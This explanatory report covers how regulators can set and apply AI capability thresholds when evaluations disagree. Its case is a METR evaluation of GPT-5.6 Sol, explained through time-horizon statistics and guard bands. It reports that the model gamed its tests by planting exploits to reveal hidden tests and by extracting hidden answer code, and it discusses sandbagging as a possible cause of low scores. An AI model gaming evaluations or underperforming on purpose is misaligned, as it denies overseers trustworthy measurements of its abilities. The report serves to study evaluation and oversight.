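# How Regulators Can Act When Estimates of an AI Model's Capabilities Differ Tenfold

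## The decision a regulator faces before the measurements are settled

A regulator may have to decide what to do about a frontier AI model when the best available measurements of its abilities differ by a factor of ten or more. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The decision matters because companies and governments now tie safety measures to what these models can do. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differed more than tenfold, and called none of them robust.

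Doing nothing in that position is also a decision. In most places a developer may release a model unless somebody stops it.

### Tests and thresholds

A capability evaluation is a test, or set of tests, meant to show what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as software problems, multiple-choice science questions or office work in a simulated workplace, then score each attempt by some rule and summarise the scores as a figure or a judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, finds that such tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may score too high on a multiple-choice test by finding shortcuts. It may also do worse in a test than it would elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

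A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a law, a regulator or a company's own framework requires stronger measures. For instance, if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer must tighten its security, control who uses the model and monitor that use. Somebody has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and that decision relies heavily on evaluations.

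### Who sets the thresholds

Companies acted before regulators did. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. OpenAI's has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At High the company must have safeguards in place, and at Critical it must halt development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. Meta's framework used the same two names for different consequences. At High the company would not release the model, and at Critical it would stop developing it. Most company thresholds are verbal descriptions, though xAI and the coding start-up Magic tied theirs to benchmark scores. As of early 2026, there was no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

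The California state law SB 53 builds on these documents. It requires frontier developers to disclose their frameworks and report incidents, but the companies still choose the capability thresholds in their frameworks.

The government sets the federal threshold and keeps it secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to help decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

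The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that this arrangement could leave gaps because a major developer can decline to take part, the criteria may turn out to be narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outsider to catch a mistake. Outsiders could not easily examine the arrangement either. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August.

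Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, one still a discussion draft, that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

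The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the Act's tiers, which run from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as hiring and border control, to uses that the law leaves alone. A general-purpose model fits this scheme poorly because the same model can be used in every tier. The Act therefore has separate duties for such models, which for the most advanced include evaluation and risk assessment. A voluntary code of practice gives developers guidance on meeting these duties.

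The EU and other rule-makers have relied on training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, to identify the most advanced models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that a rule about capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment. Compute is becoming a weaker proxy for capability because developers now also improve models by using more compute while they are running, which a training threshold doesn't count. A compute rule also determines only which models deserve a closer look, and the regulator still has to rely on evaluations for that.

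### The two errors, and who pays for them

A regulator who must act on disputed evaluations can err by restricting a harmless model or by allowing the release of a dangerous one.

Both adjectives need a baseline. One common measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model might be good at finding software flaws and still add little risk if attackers already have equally good tools. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one over successive releases, even when each looked acceptable by itself.

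A needless restriction first hurts the developer, which loses sales and falls behind less cautious rivals. It also hurts would-be users, some of whom are poorly placed to bear the loss. Executive Order 14409 names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should, where appropriate, get covered frontier models to defend their systems. If a restriction shuts them out, flaws that the model might have found remain in their systems. A restriction that stops a developer from publishing a model for anyone to download also hurts researchers and small firms, who cannot spend the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model themselves.

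The harm from a dangerous release falls largely on people who had no part in it, such as a company whose network an attacker breaks into. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure, in which the developer's costs don't include all of the product's harm to society. Liability law might make the developer pay for some of that harm. But victims find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the firms that build on the model and the users share responsibility.

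Political pressure does not reflect these losses very well. Before a release, the developer knows what a restriction will cost it and can say so, while the future victims of a bad release don't know they have reason to object. After a disaster the pressure reverses, because the victims are known and nobody can identify the hospitals that an earlier restriction would have left without a useful tool.

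### What a regulator can take back

How much of a mistake a regulator can undo depends on how the developer released the model. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone can copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, which deters many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies. Users can also remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

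With hosted access, by contrast, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can repair it for everybody at once or switch it off. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Even so, switching off a model does not undo what people did with it beforehand. An attacker who used it to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw. Hosted access can also become irreversible if somebody steals the weights, which can happen even to a model that its developer never released. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

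A needless restriction is harder to correct than it looks, because lifting it when better evidence arrives does not undo the harm it has already caused. Suppose a restriction keeps a hospital from using a tool that would have found a hole in its network, and an intruder uses the hole before the restriction is lifted. Restrictions can also remain in place after the reasons for them are gone, and Bengio and colleagues count the entrenchment of ineffective measures among the dangers of acting early.

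A regulator therefore has grounds to treat published weights and hosted access differently even when the capability estimates are identical. If the regulator misjudges a hosted model, the harm is limited to what happens before someone notices the mistake, whereas harm from published weights can continue indefinitely.

### The evidence dilemma

Better evidence would make both errors rarer, but regulators deciding whether to wait for it face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may introduce measures that are unnecessary, ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

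Regulators face this dilemma because the best AI systems improve noticeably from one month to the next, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and major legislation typically takes years. Developers make it worse when they withhold information, since they hold much of the relevant evidence, including the results of their internal tests, and have commercial reasons not to share it. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they approve medicines on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as tumour shrinkage, before anyone can say whether patients live longer.

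The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which side of the dilemma is worse. It does describe how several developers handled such a case in 2025. They could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards without settling the measurement. This does not show that the safeguards were strong enough, and Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past such protections at a fairly high rate.

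### How much evidence is enough

Hardly anyone opposes evidence-based policy in principle. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, cites directives supporting such policy from two administrations with sharply different views of regulation. People disagree about how much evidence a regulator needs before it acts, and about what counts as evidence.

One argument for a high bar is that a rule based on a guess may burden many harmless models, miss the dangerous one and be hard to repeal. The purpose clause of Executive Order 14409 similarly rejects stifling innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Another argument is that accountability matters, and a government that blocks a product should be able to show why. The Federation of American Scientists makes a version of this argument against the government's own classified tests. It wants federally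 funded research centres to act as independent assessors, so that the public need not take the NSA's judgement on faith.

On the other side, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. They also point to tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy played down the urgency, delayed regulation and protected the industry. They think AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals for doing so. They find that seven jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and China, have substantial room to do more.

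The tobacco comparison fits only in part. By 1965 the evidence that smoking kills was already strong, and demanding more of it was a way of stalling. With a frontier model in 2026, the evaluators themselves may say that they do not know. The comparison is still useful as a warning about motives. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes "issue advocates", who side with a particular policy and present evidence that narrows the choice towards it. AI has no single body that could form an expert consensus against which to check them.

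*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) could help resolve part of the dispute because it accepts more than observed harm as evidence. It also includes modelling, simulation, historical experience and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. A regulator who accepts this broader standard can act before anyone is harmed. But the dispute then shifts to the quality of the tests, which is the problem when estimates differ tenfold.

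Both sides can defend duties to test and disclose more easily than duties to withhold a model, because less is lost if the model turns out to be harmless. But testing and disclosure may not show the regulator how capable the model is. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on an estimate of its capabilities. For some AI technologies, Fry doubts that anyone can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome, a situation Fry calls deep uncertainty. A regulator in that position needs responses it can justify while the estimate remains unsettled.

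### Four responses

There are four main ones, and a regulator can combine them.

- Access restriction means letting only selected users, or selected uses, have a model. The developer may vet its customers, or the government may help to choose trusted partners, as Executive Order 14409 provides.
- Delayed release means holding a model back for a set time or until a set test is complete. The order's window of up to 30 days is a short and voluntary example.
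- A conditional licence is permission to release that carries obligations and that can lapse or that the regulator can withdraw. Belfield describes a "release gate" of this general kind, at which regulators could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training before they authorise deployment.
- Continued evaluation means testing and monitoring that go on after a model is in use, with results that can change its treatment. It suits hosted models better than published weights, because a developer cannot easily see what people do with copies on their own machines.

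## Why estimates of one model can differ by a factor of ten

METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a professional two hours. Models tend to finish such tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. To calculate a horizon, METR needs a set of tasks, a human time for each, a rule for scoring attempts and a curve to fit to the results. Any of these can change the estimate, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the scoring rule had the largest effect.

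### How METR measures a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, introduced the measure in March 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Understanding AI describes a task that takes about eight hours, in which the programmer rewrites trading code with CUDA kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) while keeping all of its existing functions.

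METR hires people to do the tasks and times them. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

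The model then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to these results:

P(success) = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, called the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

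The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so the number inside σ must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Setting β(log2 h − log2 t) equal to 1.386 and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

Suppose h is 11.3 hours, the lowest of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and β is 0.6, an illustrative value. The exponent is then −2.31, the multiplier is 0.20, and the 80% horizon is about 2.3 hours. With a steeper slope of 1.0, it would be 4.3 hours. So two people who agree about the model can quote figures that differ by a factor of five because one of them wants more reliability.

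The slope also shows why horizons change so easily. If β stays at 0.6 but the model's success rate on 11.3-hour tasks turns out to be 65% instead of 50%, the horizon roughly doubles. If the rate is 88%, the horizon grows tenfold. Because the curve is shallow, a tenfold difference can come from a change in the scores on a small number of long tasks.

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each estimate with a method called the bootstrap. It draws a new data set at random from its own results, first choosing task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, it reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. An error common to every redrawn data set, such as a bad scoring rule, does not widen the interval.

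### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

For the evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to its raw chain of thought, the text of its reasoning before it answers. METR ran its usual tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

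METR calculated the horizon under three treatments of those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Working 11,400 hours would take a person more than five years full-time. With results this far apart, METR called none of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that at 11.3 hours the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

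METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

The scores came from the developer, but undetected cheating would have raised them, so cheating cannot explain why the model looked unexceptional. Deliberate underperformance could explain it, and METR observed that the model reasoned a good deal about its test environment. The argument from the trend is weaker because it assumes that this model was not a sudden jump in capability, which is the case a regulator would most want to catch.

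Later evidence supports METR. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's later model, scores 166. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon were more than 20 times that of its contemporaries, such similar scores would be hard to explain.

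METR also disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Too few long tasks

Even if everyone accepts METR's standard method and counts cheating as failure, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of eight. It is this wide mostly because few tasks are near the limit of what the model can do.

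In January 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the original study, wrote that the confidence intervals around METR's time-horizon estimates had historically extended about a factor of two in each direction. They widened as models improved. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top was about 11 times the bottom. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

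Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In both cases the uncertainty is mostly on the upper side, and for Opus 4.6 the top of the interval is more than five times the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this to a benchmark that the best models had nearly exhausted. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The benchmark had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. If a resampled data set happens to leave out the few tasks the model fails, little pulls the fitted curve down, and it crosses 50% at a very long task length.

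In March, Alexander Barry of METR showed that a few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained on them, and Barry recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the recalculation removed a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspected that the drop reflected the noise in a small set of tasks.

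In May METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Of the three point estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, only the 11.3-hour estimate is below that threshold. The 71-hour and 270-hour estimates are best read as "above the range these tasks can reliably measure", and they aren't precise enough to compare with each other or with a legal limit.

### What counts as a success

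The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from a decision about scoring, and there are reasonable things to say for each option.

Counting a cheat as a failure fits the question "can this model do the work?", because someone who asked for a working program would not be satisfied with a rigged test result. It may also understate ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with exploiting a flaw that exists only in the test. But for a regulator worried about hacking, gaining access to files that someone meant to hide looks rather like the dangerous skill. Leaving the attempts out also affects the estimate. It left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and if a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts will overstate its ability.

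The confidence interval does not capture the effect of how cheating is scored. METR's standard method gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. The upper end is well below both other point estimates because the method scores cheating the same way in every redrawn data set. A reader who saw only these figures would not know that a different scoring decision leads to an estimate of 270 hours.

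Evaluators must also detect cheating before they can apply any rule to it. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the records of attempts, and several people then review what these searches flag. Undetected cheating counts as success under every rule. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a second evaluator who used the same tasks with different instructions might get a different horizon for the same model.

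### The curve and the human times

The choice of curve matters less than the scoring rule. In the March note for METR, Barry refitted the results with eleven alternatives to the standard curve. Reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Much of this comes from the easiest tasks. The standard curve predicts that a strong model is almost certain to pass a one-minute task, but even strong models occasionally fail one. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To show this, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although its record was now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

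One of the alternatives gives all models the same slope. It predicted results on unseen task families better than anything else Barry tried, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, started from that version and dropped the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

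That changes the estimates mainly for models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the Berkeley curves and their starting point nearly coincide. But the set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that length. Horizons of 71 and 270 hours might represent almost the same ability if difficulty barely rises there too, or very different abilities if it rises steeply.

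The human times are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Errors among the longest tasks tend to be overestimates, because the largest values in a noisy list are more likely to be too large than too small, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry tried to remove the effect by adding extra noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

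Other choices would raise the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, although a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

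These uncertainties alone could not have produced the tenfold disagreement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them change an estimate by a factor of about two, and Barry found that estimates from reasonable choices of curve generally stay inside the published intervals.

### What the score means outside the test

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe performance only on METR's tasks, and a regulator cares about what happens outside them. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR therefore likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, rather than someone who has worked on it for years. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

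Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a follow-up study that Kwa summarises for METR, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These gaps are wider than the one between the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A software horizon is also of little use to a regulator concerned about biological weapons, even if its interval is narrow.

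In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the time horizons implied by METR's chart, meaning the lengths of task AI can complete, with data from OpenAI and Google about AI on real work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because Naam inferred the METR horizons from Epoch AI's index instead of using measured ones. The direction of the gap is still credible, because OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

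Measured horizons can also understate what AI can do. By early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler to precise specifications. Either would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but no one would have expected them from a 12-hour horizon.

### What longer tasks fixed

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

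The longer tasks raise the ceiling on what METR can measure reliably. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR would have had to mark a 40-hour result on the old task set as unreliable. But METR has estimated how long people would need for the new tasks, so the human times are still uncertain. Longer tasks also can't settle whether a cheating attempt counts as a success.

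The open-ended tasks address a different weakness, the gap between checkable work and work that needs judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although they rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A regulator could not have learned this from the old chart, but the results are coarse and rest on the opinion of a few experts. Matt Putz, a co-author, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

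### Why the trend is steadier than any single estimate

Most of these errors affect METR's finding about growth much less. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons themselves changed far more.

If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, but horizons still double in the same number of months. Kwa wrote for METR that it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because later models reach several hours. Kwa considered the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's exact horizon.

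The doubling time has shortened, however. Ziegler and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration in 2024, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. These rates can be used to express a tenfold disagreement as time. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about 23 months at the older pace and 12 at the newer one. If the newer pace holds, two evaluators who differ tenfold over a model disagree about whether it has abilities that the field would otherwise reach about a year later.

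An error that grows with task length, however, changes the trend's slope. Kwa passes on a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would have a similar effect. A regulator also has to decide about one model, and a steady trend gives a sensible starting guess for that model but cannot show whether it is an exception.

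### What more testing can shrink

More attempts at the same tasks would help little. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often a model's repeated attempts at a task either all passed or all failed. If each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, this would happen on about 60% of tasks, but it happened on 83%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always passed a third, always failed a third and gave mixed results on the rest. After two or three attempts at a task, another three mostly repeat the earlier results.

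New tasks help a lot if they are long enough that the model fails some of them, but they are expensive. If four professionals each time themselves on a 40-hour task, METR pays for 160 hours of skilled work before any model attempts it, and some of the four may fail. Measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, would take far more tasks. Kwa estimated for METR that it would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty.

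Timing more people on each task reduces the noise in the estimated task length. Under the noise model that Barry fitted for METR, a single timing has an 80% chance of falling within a factor of about 2.7 of the true length, and the average of four timings has the same chance of falling within a factor of about 1.6. Regulators would still have to decide which professionals should set the standard and how to treat people who gave up.

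The choice of scoring rule depends more on agreement than on data. An evaluator can fix the bugs that made cheating possible and rerun the affected tasks, which turns some disputed attempts into clear passes or failures. But that takes time, and a model that found one bug may find another. To score the attempts that remain in dispute, someone has to decide what the estimate will be used for.

Uncertainty about whether test results carry over to real work is the hardest to reduce, because testing a model on a thousand more self-contained software tasks would not help. Reducing it requires different evidence, such as records of how much time people spend checking and correcting an AI's work on real projects. Developers hold most of that evidence, and it exists mainly for models that people already use.

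## What a wide estimate means at a threshold

A capability threshold requires a yes-or-no decision, so a regulator has to decide what to do when the range of an estimate includes values both above and below it. Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. No such law exists, but applying it to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how one would work.

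### Three scores and a 40-hour limit

METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. To calculate the chance that the model is over the limit, the regulator has to treat each estimate's confidence interval as a probability distribution. Strictly, though, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. It gives the probability of the true value only if the regulator had no reason beforehand to favour some horizons over others. Other benchmarks had given it a reason by suggesting that the model was unexceptional, so the probabilities are only a rough guide.

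If cheating counts as failure, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. The upper end is exactly at the limit, so there is about a 2.5% chance that the model is over it.

If METR leaves the attempts out, the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimate of 71 hours is much closer to the bottom than to the top, even on a logarithmic scale, and the answer depends on how the regulator treats this lopsidedness. Assume that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve centred on 71 hours. In a bell curve, 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. There are two natural ways to calculate the standard deviation:

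- From the lower half of the interval, it is ln(71/13)/1.96, or 0.87. The limit is ln(71/40), or 0.57, below the centre. That is 0.66 standard deviations, which gives a 75% chance of being over 40 hours.
- From the full width of the interval, it is ln(11,400/13)/3.92, or 1.73. The limit is then only 0.33 standard deviations below the centre, and the chance is 63%.

METR published no interval for the estimate of over 270 hours. But even if a lower bound were as small a fraction of that estimate as 13 hours is of 71, it would be about 49 hours. So if cheating counts as success, the model is almost certainly over the limit.

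In this example, the scoring rule matters more than sampling error. A regulator who accepts METR's standard scoring can be fairly confident that the model is under 40 hours, while one who counts cheating as success can be fairly confident that it is over 40 hours. Giving the three scoring rules equal weight would put the chance at a little over one half, but that figure would depend on weights that nobody has measured.

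How much the dispute matters depends on the limit. If the limit were 5 hours, the model would have about a 97.5% chance of exceeding it even under METR's standard scoring, and the regulator could ignore the argument about cheating. If the limit were 16 hours, the highest horizon that METR's old task set could measure reliably, the chance would be about 30% under the standard scoring and 96% with the cheating attempts left out, assuming the regulator fits each half of the interval separately. Legislators would do well to check what the available tests can measure before they choose a limit.

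### Guard bands

Laboratories have a similar problem when they test whether a product meets a legal limit. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces the measurement standard JCGM 106, which explains how to handle it. The standard distinguishes a tolerance limit on the true value from an acceptance limit on the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band. In one of its examples, waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. An inspector who wanted to be confident of compliance might accept only samples that measured below 8.

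The standard defines "consumer's risk" as the chance that the inspector passes an item over the limit, and "producer's risk" as the chance that the inspector fails an acceptable one. Moving the acceptance limit further inside the legal limit reduces the consumer's risk but increases the producer's.

For the 40-hour limit, suppose that 95% of measured horizons fall within a factor of 3.5 of the true one, which is about the ratio between the top of METR's interval and its 11.3-hour estimate. If the regulator will tolerate a 5% chance that a model measured right at the acceptance limit has a true horizon over 40 hours, it has to set the acceptance limit at about 14 hours.

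| Acceptance limit | Chance that a model with a true horizon of 60 hours passes | Chance that a model with a true horizon of 20 hours fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (no guard band) | 26% | 14% |
| 14 hours | 1% | 71% |

The guard band nearly eliminates misses in this example, but the regulator would also stop most models that are at only half the legal limit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision and leaves it outside the standard.

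A regulator can also set a maximum probability of false acceptance instead of a fixed acceptance limit. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, includes rules of this kind. With a maximum of 5%, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's standard scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, although its estimate was almost the same at about 12 hours, because its interval extended to 66 hours. That implies a chance of about 8% that its true value was over 40 hours. Such a rule gives developers a reason to pay for better measurement, since a narrower interval can allow a model to pass.

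Guard bands are useless when intervals are very wide. With the cheating attempts left out, the top of METR's interval is 160 times the estimate. If a regulator assumed the same proportional uncertainty for every model and tolerated a 2.5% risk of passing one that is over the 40-hour limit, the acceptance limit would be about 15 minutes, and every frontier model of 2026 would fail. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a summary of a guide for chemical laboratories, warns that the choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution can also change the verdict. In the 40-hour example, a rule that restricted models with at least a 70% chance of being over the limit would restrict GPT-5.6 Sol if the assumed distribution gave a 75% chance, but not if it gave 63%.

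JCGM 106 also applies only to a quantity with an essentially unique true value, after the laboratory has corrected all recognised significant systematic errors. A disputed time horizon does not meet these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol has no single true horizon until somebody decides how to treat cheating. A guard band wide enough to cover both 11.3 and 270 hours would only hide the need for that decision. The law, or the regulator's guidance under it, has to define success before it can allow for the remaining error.

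### Who has to prove what

A guard band can also be on the other side of the limit. An authority that wants to punish someone over a banned substance should be confident that the sample exceeds the limit, so it acts only on measurements well above the limit. LabRulez contrasts this case with testing the nickel content of steel, where the emphasis is on being right when accepting a batch.

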